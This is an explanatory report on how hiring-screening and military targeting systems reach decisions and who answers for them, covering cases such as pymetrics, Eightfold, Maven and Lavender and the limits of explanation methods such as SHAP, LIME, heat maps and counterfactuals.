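# Explainability and Accountability of Automated Decisions in Hiring and Military Targeting

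## How hiring and targeting systems reach a decision, and who must answer for it

Employers and armed forces both use software to sort through more cases than their staff could examine by hand. A company that receives thousands of applications for one job may have a program score them, so that recruiters read only those near the top. An air force with more drone video than its analysts can watch may have a program mark vehicles, buildings or people that might be targets. In both settings the software is usually a decision-support system, which means it recommends or ranks while a person formally decides. Explainability is the degree to which anyone can find out why the software gave a particular output. Accountability concerns who must give reasons for the resulting decision, and what happens to them if the reasons are bad.

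Most of these programs are models, whose behavior comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of an older, rule-based military tool that uses a fixed formula to compute an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. To build a model, a learning algorithm goes through a large set of past cases, matches inputs to outcomes, and arrives at a set of features with a weight for each, as Busuioc explains in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A feature is an input the model uses, such as years of experience or the number of phones a person has used. The finished model then applies the same features and weights to new people or places.

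### One job application

Outsiders rarely see a screening system from the inside, but Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) did for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They studied pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened applicants for 156 employers in their data between December 2018 and December 2022.

After someone applies for a job, the employer sends them to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 short games. The games measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. Pymetrics turns the record of play into a long list of features and reuses that list if the same person applies for another pymetrics-screened job within 330 days.

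By then, pymetrics has already built the model for the position. It used the gameplay of at least 50 people who held the job at that employer as positive examples, and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The model therefore measures how closely an applicant's play resembles that of the chosen employees, compared with the random profiles. The employer influences the result mainly by choosing those employees.

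The model *f* takes an applicant's features *x* and outputs a score *p* = *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 then turns the score into a recommendation, with applicants above it labeled "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend." Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 therefore get opposite recommendations despite nearly identical scores. Some employers prefer a finer display, with five tiers, or red, yellow and green labels in the recruiter's software. The recruiter can use the colors to decide which files to read first, but they don't show the reasons for that order.

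On average, each position drew 2,404 applications and 41.8% of applications fell below the threshold, or roughly a thousand per job. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as equivalent to rejection, since no hiring team could read every application. That assumption about recruiters is reasonable at this volume, but they also cite earlier work on smaller applicant pools, where employers short-listed between 18% and 31% of the people whom the software had ranked in the bottom half.

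Other vendors score résumés. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of Eightfold, the company its authors work for. A parser removes the name, location and phone number from the résumé and sorts the rest into skills, experience and education. Match Score, a model Eightfold trained on past hiring data, then rates the fit between résumé and job. In the company's test on about 10,000 candidate-job pairs, a rating at or above the median counted as "select." The test counted a candidate as successful if the employer had, for instance, invited them to an on-site interview, made an offer or hired them. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with employers' decisions, which may or may not reflect how well people performed in the job.

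In their January 2026 lawsuit, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc.*, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that Eightfold gathers information applicants never submitted, scores applicants from 0 to 5 in half-point steps and gives employers a ranked list. They say employers often discard the lower-ranked applicants before any human looks at them. The plaintiffs cite Eightfold's own privacy policy as evidence that it collects data from LinkedIn, GitHub and similar sites. They also allege that it collected Kistler's location and device activity, but only on "information and belief," the legal phrase for something a party suspects but cannot yet document. Applicants have no easy way to learn which inputs went into their own scores.

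### One target

*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides the US military's formal targeting process into six phases. A commander sets objectives and priorities. Staff study the adversary and develop candidate targets, then work out which weapons or other means could affect them. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the effects. During this process, subordinate commands nominate targets for a prioritized list, and a military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know in advance, while dynamic targeting covers those that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, and leaves much less time for all of these steps.

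US military targeting already requires written reasons. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes rules that require staff to cite their sources in an Electronic Target Folder. The folder holds the evidence that a building is, for example, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store. Intelligence agencies vet the target before it can go forward.

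Software now does part of the work that comes before and after that judgment. The main American platform is Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pieced together how it works from public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

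The platform takes in data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources; the US command for the Middle East used 179 sources in 2024. A computer-vision model, which has learned to recognize objects in images, finds, say, a vehicle in live video and draws a yellow box around it. Blue boxes mark no-strike zones. An analyst can review the label. A user then selects the vehicle as a target, and another algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, based on constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. The platform also includes large language models, which produce text. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can process thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action.

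Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish systems that describe, for example by marking what is in a picture with a yellow box, from those that predict and those that prescribe an action. They note that many systems do several of these at once. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives an example in which a system reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and advises striking it with long-range artillery.

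Some systems rate people. According to press accounts that Nadibaidze and colleagues review, the US National Security Agency's SKYNET program scored everyone in phone records from Pakistan's mobile network on their travel, contacts and daily routines. Suspected couriers for terrorist groups received high scores. The scores reportedly informed drone strikes, probably as one source among several. SKYNET and pymetrics use similar procedures. Both turn recorded behavior into features, then use those features to score how much a person resembles a chosen group.

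US officials stress that people stay in charge. Schuyler Moore, a technology chief at the Middle East command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in February 2024 and that humans double-checked its recommendations. How much checking each target gets is less clear. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. It also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. These figures do not prove that anyone skipped a check, since many people can work in parallel. CSIS says the speed need not reduce analytical rigor, but its figures cover only output and staffing and don't show whether the targeting decisions were correct.

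The human role may also shrink to a single step. After conversations with Palantir representatives, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that operators can automate parts of the software so far that a person approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. The ICRC worries about merging steps in this way, because a person who once took part in each stage of the analysis can then only accept or refuse the final product. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that should raise doubts, adds to the risk.

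### What an explanation is, and what accountability consists of

An explanation of a model's output describes why the model gave that output for a particular case, in a form its audience can use. A faithful explanation gives the actual causes of the output, whether or not they sound plausible.

An explanation can easily be understandable without being faithful to how the model reached its result. Suppose a game-based model gives an applicant 0.46, and the recruiter tells the applicant that the planning game went badly. The applicant understands this, and it may be true of the game, but it is a faithful explanation only if the planning features pulled the score below 0.5. If reaction times in another game did that, the applicant has a believable explanation but doesn't know what lowered the score. Similarly, a commander may be told that a vehicle has the outline of a tank when the model responded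 to the military base in the background.

Busuioc adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A claim that someone is accountable therefore needs to specify who answers, to whom, for what, and with what possible consequences.

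The party that must answer for a decision is always a person or an organization. In hiring, it is the employer, the vendor or both. In targeting, the ICRC holds responsible the individuals who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, along with their commanders, and says they cannot transfer any of that responsibility to a computer program. It acknowledges that automated targeting systems may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. Those responsible may have to answer to a court, a regulator, a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a superior officer. The consequence can be a penalty, a duty to fix the system, or redress for the person harmed.

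When a model advises and a person decides, it is difficult to establish what someone must answer for. Busuioc points out that both stages of such a decision need examining: how the model reached its output, and how that output influenced the person's choice. A recruiter may be able to justify reading the files marked green first without knowing why one file was marked red. In targeting, an engineer may know exactly why a model flagged a building but not whether the commander relied on the flag.

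Several different people therefore need an explanation, and they need it for different purposes.

| Who | In hiring | In targeting | What they need it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Vendor's engineers | Contractor's or military engineers | Finding out whether the model relies on something it should not |
| User | Recruiter, hiring manager | Analyst, commander, legal adviser | Deciding whether to follow this output |
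| Affected person | Applicant | Survivors, relatives | Correcting false data, contesting the decision |
| Investigator | Auditor, regulator, researcher | Military inquiry, outside investigator | Establishing what went wrong and whether it will recur |
| Court | Judge in an employment or consumer case | Military or international court | Judging whether the decision was lawful |

An explanation that helps one reader may be useless to another. An engineer could use a list of several hundred feature weights, but a job applicant would learn nothing from it. A court can wait years for an expert's analysis, while a commander needs the explanation before the strike, sometimes within minutes. The ICRC asks that users be able to understand an output and to challenge it, for example by checking it against another source of information.

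### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people who need to know or understand how it works cannot. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, applies a computer-science classification of the causes of opacity to military targeting. There are three causes: intentional concealment, lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how the model works and how people think. All three also occur in hiring.

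Militaries classify information about targeting systems, which Sullivan considers appropriate. In hiring, companies withhold information as commercial secrets. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that many applicants do not know that Eightfold exists, let alone that it has rated them. Even Bommasani and colleagues, who received millions of records from pymetrics, worked under a non-disclosure agreement that covered the companies' proprietary information.

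Even if every secret were disclosed, lack of technical knowledge would still be an obstacle. Sullivan expects that few members of the public could understand a targeting platform well enough to debate it as policy. A recruiter with a published copy of the pymetrics model would have much the same trouble, because the model would consist of numerical weights on measurements of how people play games.

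Sullivan thinks mismatch is the most serious problem because expertise does not remove it. A neural network, the type of model behind most recent advances in AI, may have millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A single prediction can take millions of operations, and even someone who traced them all would not find steps that correspond to human reasons. Match Score has a neural network component. An Eightfold engineer quoted in the Kistler complaint says the system first uses a language model to turn résumés and job descriptions into numerical representations of their meaning. The engineer says it then adds "interpretable features," such as the overlap in skills, and calls the last step "explainable." If that is right, some of what Eightfold's applicants cannot see could be explained to them but is withheld by choice.

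Mismatch differs from unpredictability because a model's results can be repeatable even when they come with no reason that a person would recognize. The ICRC contrasts rule-based tools, which always give the same output for the same input, with learned models, which work on probabilities. The pymetrics models do not fit this contrast because they learned from data and produce a probability-like score, yet Bommasani and colleagues could rerun them and get the same result each time.

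Each cause calls for a different remedy. A court order or a disclosure law can end concealment, and training or an independent expert can make up for missing knowledge. Neither disclosure nor expertise is enough to resolve mismatch, which requires either a simpler model or a method for explaining the complex one.

### Who is able to complain

The two settings differ most in what the affected person can do about the decision. A rejected applicant is alive, usually knows about the rejection, and can in principle go to a regulator or a court. Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for jobs at PayPal through an Eightfold link in December 2025. She got no interview and had sued by late January. Her complaint is largely about how little she could find out, but she was able to take it to court.

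People hit by a missile usually have no way to challenge the decision to strike. Survivors and relatives may not know which state fired, much less that a model proposed the target, and the evidence is in the attacker's classified files. The force that carried out the strike is often the first to investigate it. After a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Iran in 2026, US Central Command made the preliminary assessment. As the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarizes it, American maps failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school, and the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not the new technology.

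## Why models built on large, mixed data are hard to explain

Training data consists of the past cases that a learning algorithm uses to set a model's weights, and input data is what the finished model receives about one person or place. If the preliminary US assessment of the Iranian school strike is right, the outdated map was faulty input data, and even a perfect model would have produced a wrong output from it. Someone who asks why a model gave a certain output may therefore be asking about the input data, the millions of past cases in the training data, or the calculation that connects them.

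Popoola and Sheppard (2026) focus on the model's computation in their survey of research on explanations, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They attribute models' predictive success to the ability to find patterns involving many features at once in large, diverse datasets, and say this ability also makes the computations hard to follow. Complexity is a large part of the problem, but faulty records and doubtful labels would make even a very simple model's results hard to explain.

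### The data behind three systems

In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik say they believe Eightfold's applicant scores draw on the résumé, material from public sources such as blogs and conferences, data on comparable employees at other companies, and Eightfold's own predictions about the applicant's personality and future. They quote a privacy policy that covers inferences about a person's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes." The law firm Akin Gump (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert" in its summary of the case.

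Eightfold disputes much of this. In a statement that HR Brew (2026) published, the company says it works with data that candidates submit to its customers or that customers provide, and that candidates can view and correct errors. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We do not scrape social media and the like."

The plaintiffs and Eightfold may partly be talking about different data. In marketing quoted by the plaintiffs, Eightfold advertises more than 1.5 billion data points, including the profiles of more than a billion people, partly from public sources such as job boards. A company could train a model on such data and still score each applicant only on what the applicant and the employer supplied. Eightfold's denial would then be true of the data used for scoring, but applicants would still know little about the data used for training.

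Accounts of Lavender, a tool the Israeli military uses in Gaza, differ on what it is. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a model that scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) describes a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. It says the intelligence its analysts use to identify targets includes satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, sensors, enemy documents and open sources. According to GZERO Media, the army loaded Lavender with data on known Hamas operatives, along with location data, social media profiles and cell phone information.

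Human Rights Watch bases its technical account on a 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, and a 2021 book by the unit's head, Yossi Sariel. It believes the presentation was about Lavender or another tool that uses the same technology. In the book, Sariel suggests that sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, might make a person look more suspicious. Human Rights Watch cautions that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know which data raises a person's score.

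Public accounts of Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind Maven Smart System, describe its data only in broad categories. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the program aimed to combine text with live sensor feeds. The Pentagon and several contractors trained its detection models on images and video from drones and other aerial and space-based sensors. Shabibi, citing Manson's book on the program, adds that the early training material included thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

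### Errors from joining records

To build a profile of someone, a system has to decide which records belong to that person. It may match records by name, email address, phone number or face, and any of these can produce a wrong match. Suppose 20 sources each attach a wrong record to 1% of people, and the errors are independent. The chance that a profile contains no wrong records is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so about 18% of profiles would contain at least one.

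In practice, errors often cluster, because people with a common name or a shared family phone tend to get wrong records from several sources. An average of 0.2 wrong records per person could mean that 20% of profiles contain one wrong record each, or that 1% of profiles contain 20 each. Knowing the accuracy of each source is therefore not enough to tell whether many people have slightly faulty profiles or a few people have very faulty ones.

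These errors are hard to see because the model receives the finished profile as a row of numbers. An entry such as "phones used this year: 4" doesn't show that two of the phones belong to a cousin. If the entry raised the score, an explanation that accurately described the model would repeat the error about the person.

Human Rights Watch considers a phone an unreliable stand-in for its owner in a war zone, where people may suddenly have to change numbers or devices. A Lieber Institute article on facial recognition in Gaza also warns of false matches, which are more likely when the lighting is poor or the person is moving or at an awkward angle to the camera.

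Combining records can also make evidence look stronger than it is, because the sources may not be independent. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes how the Gospel, an Israeli tool that suggests buildings for analysts to examine, may connect satellite images, phone data and informants' reports that mention the same location. If analysts looked at a building only because a phone led them there, the satellite image is weak evidence that the right person lives in it, and linking the phone to the wrong person would undermine both the phone data and the image.

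Source data can also be out of date. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found a file that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census alongside recent information on troops and civilian movements. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the file, though the data resembled press descriptions of a system for monitoring evacuations. The IDF says it regularly updates Lavender and verifies the data, but its public account gives no error rate.

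### Labels that record a judgment

A learning algorithm needs examples with known answers, and in both hiring and military targeting, somebody has to decide what those answers are. Eightfold's test used employers' decisions as the answers. By that standard, someone the employer hired and soon fired counts as a success, while a capable person who never got an interview counts as a failure.

Human Rights Watch says Lavender likely uses positive-unlabeled learning. The algorithm starts with a list of people whom the military suspects of belonging to an armed group. It looks for characteristics that are common on the list, then searches the general population for others who share them. Everyone else in the population is unlabeled rather than confirmed to be a civilian.

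The simplest mathematical version of this method shows how much depends on the list. Assume that everyone on it really is a militant, and that it is a random sample of all militants. Let *c* be the share of militants who are on the list, and let *x* be a set of features, such as frequent phone changes and certain contacts. Then:

P(on the list | *x*) = *c* × P(militant | *x*)

The data gives only the left side. Suppose 20% of the people with a certain set of features are on the list. If the list contains half of all militants, 40% of the people with those features are militants. If it contains a quarter, 80% are. The records are consistent with both figures, so choosing between them requires an estimate of *c*, which depends on further assumptions.

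The formula also fails if the list includes people who are not militants. In a passage quoted by GZERO Media, a person who had worked with Lavender's developers said its training data came partly from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff "aren't considered militants." A model trained partly on these employees would learn to detect their habits. Human Rights Watch raises a related concern about Israel's broad definitions of terrorist groups, under which the military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank. Human Rights Watch does not claim to know that these definitions shaped Lavender's training.

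The pymetrics models had a similar weakness, because their negative examples included random profiles, some of which may have belonged to people who would have done the job well. A rejected applicant could learn from a faithful explanation only that they played differently from the chosen employees. Whether that difference makes them unsuitable depends on how the employer chose those employees.

### Features that stand in for one another

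In 2018, Reuters reported on a recruiting tool that Amazon had built to rank résumés and later abandoned. Anzenberg and colleagues recount that the model had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club." The word was a proxy, a feature that stands in for another trait, in this case sex. An algorithm can find such a proxy even when the data has no field for sex. If an employer mostly hired men in the past, words that appear mainly on women's résumés will correlate with rejection, and the algorithm will give them a negative weight.

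Deleting the word does not solve the problem if the name of a women's college, a sport or a scholarship carries the same information. Each of these may have only a small effect, and none looks improper on its own. An engineer who examined the weights one at a time could easily miss their combined effect.

Targeting systems may depend on proxies by design. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes the features that make someone a lawful target from proxies, which only tend to accompany those features. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is a proxy for that membership. In Wolf's example, members of armed groups in Gaza wear no such uniform, so a system would have to combine many weak proxies.

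Wolf illustrates this with ten invented features. Someone with all ten has a 90% probability of belonging to the armed group. With nine, the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing. Some features count against membership. Being female, for example, could lower the probability to 0.1%. *+972 Magazine* reported that Lavender produced a rating from 1 to 100, and Wolf can say only that the system combined its features "in some unknown way" to do so.

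Interactions between features make it hard even to say how much one feature contributed. Imagine a model that gives a score of 60% to people who changed both their phone and their address, and 5% to everyone else. For someone who changed both, adding the phone change first leaves the score at 5%, so the address change gets credit for the entire 55-point increase. In the opposite order, the phone change gets all the credit. Both accounts describe the model correctly, so any method that gives each feature its own share needs a rule for splitting the joint effect.

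### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Many different models often fit the same training data equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Two perfectly correlated features are enough to produce it. Suppose that for every applicant in the training data, the number of years since graduation equals the number of years of work experience. If a linear model's weights on these two features add up to 0.06, splitting the 0.06 differently between them doesn't change any of those applicants' scores.

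| Model | Weight on years since graduation | Weight on years of experience | Score with 10 years of each | Score with 10 years since graduation, 5 of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

No test on the original data can distinguish the four models, but they give different results for someone who applies after five years of caring for a parent. With a threshold of 0.5, models A and D recommend this applicant and B and C do not. Model D also gives applicants lower scores for having more experience. Which model the employer gets may depend on a technical setting or, in more complex models, on the random numbers that start the training. The employer may therefore have no job-related reason to give an applicant who asks why the model counts experience instead of time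 since graduation.

Wolf describes a similar danger in targeting. If the targets in the training data mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another, a model can separate them by appearance or dress. It would perform well on that data but flag civilians as targets in places where they belong to the first group.

Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but equally accurate models still disagree. Anzenberg and colleagues gave several language models from 2024 and 2025 the same résumés, without race, names or other identifying details. GPT-4o and Llama 4-Maverick had the same accuracy score, 0.76, which is roughly the chance of ranking a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one. Yet GPT-4o selected Hispanic applicants at 94% of the rate of the group it selected most often, compared with 71% for Llama 4-Maverick. The gap suggests that the two models weighed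 the résumés differently, but selection rates can't show which features caused it.

Even a single model can reach the same result in different ways. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for a protected trait such as race. Both get the loan, but the model penalizes one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. Checking only the outcomes would not reveal this difference in treatment.

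### What pretraining adds

Many newer systems include a pretrained model, which a developer first trains on a huge general collection of text or images and then uses for a particular task. This makes it much harder to know what the model learned from. If Eightfold's advertised figure of a billion profiles is right, a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 300 years to view them all. Software can count the words in such a collection or search it for known problems, but nobody can read and judge it all as a personnel manager might judge 50 employee files. The large language models that Anzenberg and colleagues tested are even harder to trace because their training text comes from across the internet, and that text also includes the internet's stereotypes.

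Pretrained models also store what they have learned in a form that is difficult to read. Match Score first turns texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The complaint quotes an Eightfold engineer's example, in which the system can recognize that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may have similar abilities, although their titles and industries differ. Usually no single number in a list stands for "machine learning" or "finance."

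A toy network with two internal units, each holding one number, shows why these models are hard to explain. Suppose finance experience adds 1 to both units, while statistics experience adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Finance then gives (1, 1) and statistics gives (1, −1), so distinguishing them requires reading both units. But if management experience adds 2 to the first unit only, even both units together can't distinguish an applicant with finance and statistics experience from a manager with neither, because both applicants produce (2, 0).

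Researchers call this sharing of units superposition. Real networks have thousands of units or more, and most concepts are absent from any given text, so such confusions are rare enough for the network to work well. An engineer can print out every number in the network and still not know which concepts are present.

Match Score's second step produces features with ordinary names, but some of these features are themselves predictions. According to the complaint, "title progression" includes the applicant's likely future job titles, and another component estimates how likely the applicant is to join a company like the one hiring. Eightfold derives such features with models built from hundreds of millions of profiles and job texts. A final model then combines them into a score, using tens of millions of past candidate-job pairs with known outcomes. Eightfold could therefore truthfully tell an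 applicant that title progression lowered the score, but the applicant would still not know why the system predicted poor career progress.

### Unknown data and unintelligible models

An applicant who gets a low score because their file contains someone else's job history needs to see the file and have the employer or vendor correct it. A simpler model would not help, since even a five-line scorecard would use the wrong history. Correcting every record, however, would not make the numbers inside a language model any easier to interpret.

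Human Rights Watch blurs this difference when it writes that machine-learning systems "by design, do not allow for scrutiny." The Israeli military could show an inspector much of what Human Rights Watch could not find out about Lavender, such as which features the tool uses. Wolf thinks that even an operator with access to the data would be unlikely to retrace how a system classified someone, given the number of features and the time pressure of military operations. Wolf considers it more realistic for the operator to look at the proposed target and some of the underlying data and ask whether the result seems right. Access to the data would therefore be useful even when the model remains opaque.

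A disclosure order cannot recover information about data that was never recorded. If a vendor merges 20 sources without recording which one supplied each entry, a court can obtain the merged profile but cannot trace an error in it to its source. The vendor has to record the source of each entry from the start.

Doubtful labels also need to be checked against independent evidence. Disclosure can reveal that "successful" meant "got an interview," and a simple model can show which features predict interviews, but neither can establish that the people who got interviews were good at the job. An employer would have to compare scores with later performance, including that of some people whom the model ranked low. A military would need independent evidence about who on its list was actually a militant. Without it, the military could not measure how often its proxies single out the wrong people,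 which is the first precaution Wolf proposes for choosing proxies.

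## What explanation methods compute, and their mathematical limits

Even with accurate records and well-tested labels, an employer or a military would still have to explain how its model got from one person's data to a score. Most tools for this are post-hoc methods, which an engineer applies to a finished model without changing it. Some tools divide the score among the features, for example, while others look for a change that would have reversed the decision. A rejected applicant can therefore get several different explanations that are all correct.

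### Dividing a score among features

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a popular version that borrows a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to split a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much the score changes each time, and averages each feature's contribution over every possible order:

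φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and consider two features, a professional certificate (A) and five years of experience (B). An applicant with neither scores 0. The certificate alone gives 10, the experience alone gives 20, and both together give 50.

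| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B first, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

For an applicant with both features, the rule therefore attributes 20 points to the certificate and 30 to the experience. It would split the 55-point effect of changing both phone and address equally, giving 27.5 points to each.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only rule with all three properties they consider desirable. The credits add up to the difference between the score and a reference score. A feature missing from the case gets no credit. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's credit does not fall.

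The proof does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot accept a blank, so SHAP substitutes values from other cases. The example above used a comparison applicant with neither feature. If the comparison applicant instead has the certificate (A), replacing A with that applicant's value changes nothing. The score starts at 10 and rises to 50 when B is added, so A receives 0 and B receives 40. Although the model, the applicant and the score of 50 are unchanged, a recruiter would conclude from the first explanation that the certificate accounted for two-fifths of the score, and from the second that it made no difference.

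The choice of comparison also matters in targeting. An analyst who compares a man's score with the average resident's learns why he stands out from the population. A comparison with police officers or aid workers, who may also travel a lot and have many contacts, would better show whether the model can tell him apart from them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this type depends on such choices and that anyone who publishes an attribution should state them. For a hiring vendor, that would include telling the recruiter which applicants served as the comparison.

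Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much can go wrong with explanations, using a hypothetical moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. A man who lifts well gets a score of 1, and the average score is 0.9, so the explanation divides the difference of 0.1 between his sex and his lifting ability.

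Under Lundberg and Lee's original definition, SHAP fills in missing features using only applicants who share the known ones. Everyone in the data who lifts well is male, so knowing that someone lifts well raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. SHAP therefore assigns 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability. An auditor could conclude that the two matter equally, although the model ignores lifting ability. If the method instead draws the missing values from all applicants, sex gets the full 0.1 and lifting ability gets nothing. However, the model must then score combinations that never occur in the data, such as a woman who lifts well, and its output for them may have nothing to do with how it treats real applicants.

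### Approximating the model around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains a decision by testing what happens to similar inputs. For a résumé, it makes thousands of copies with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, with one weight per word, that predicts the model's scores on these copies. The copies most similar to the original count most. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimizes

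L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *L* is the error *g* makes in imitating the real model *f*, π gives more weight to nearby copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice, the user usually caps the number of words in the explanation.

LIME would give a recruiter a short list of words that raised or lowered a résumé's score. If Amazon's engineers had run LIME on their résumé tool, "women's" might have appeared with a negative weight. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The model classified 94% of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting," which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

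LIME can explain a decision only in terms of the pieces it removes. For images, these are patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro." No single patch makes a photograph sepia, so no list of patches can explain the label. The same problem could arise with aerial images if a detector responded to haze or the time of day. LIME's weights also depend on which random copies it draws, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the resulting uncertainty.

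LIME's simple formula may also approximate the model poorly. If the model's score rises and falls sharply even among very similar résumés, no set of fixed word weights will match it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can measure this error on the altered résumé copies it generates and report it to the user.

### Heat maps for images

A heat map colors the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. A more elaborate method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference image and gradually turns it into the real one, adding up the effects along the way:

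credit to pixel *j* = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × average gradient at *j* between the reference and the image

Here xⱼ is the pixel's brightness in the image and rⱼ is its brightness in the reference, which is often completely black. With a black reference, the formula gives no credit to black pixels, however much the model relied on them. A black vehicle on pale sand would be blank on the map, while the sand around it could be highlighted. With a white reference, the vehicle would get credit and any pure white areas would not.

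A heat map could show a targeting officer that a "tank" detection depended on the buildings behind the vehicle. The map would be much less useful if it highlighted the vehicle itself, because it would not show whether the model had responded to a gun barrel, a shadow or the general shape. A tractor that the model mistook for a tank could produce the same map.

### Changes that would reverse the decision

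A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have led to a different decision, such as "with two more matching skills, you would have passed." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed these explanations for automated decisions under European data protection law. They give the applicant something to act on without requiring the company to disclose its model.

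Most decisions have many counterfactuals. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to an applicant's score for each year of experience and 0.05 for each skill that matches the job, and an applicant scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.50. The applicant would reach the threshold with five more years of experience, two more matching skills, or one more matching skill and three more years. Any combination that adds at least 0.10 is a valid counterfactual, and nothing in the model makes one of them the real reason for the rejection.

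Engineers usually pick the smallest change, which requires a way to compare years of experience with skills. If one year counts the same as one skill, adding two skills is a smaller change than adding five years. A vendor might instead divide each change by how much applicants typically differ. If applicants typically differ by ten years of experience and two skills, adding five years is half the typical difference and adding two skills is all of it, so adding five years is the smaller change.

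Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that no calculation on the training data can settle this, because the data does not show how hard it is for a particular person to gain a skill or a year of experience. They also note that people cannot always change one feature at a time. In their example, a loan applicant who needs a higher income may get it by changing jobs, which resets the length of employment to zero and can lead to another rejection. An applicant who stays and waits for a raise might qualify with a smaller increase than the explanation called for, because the length of employment also grows.

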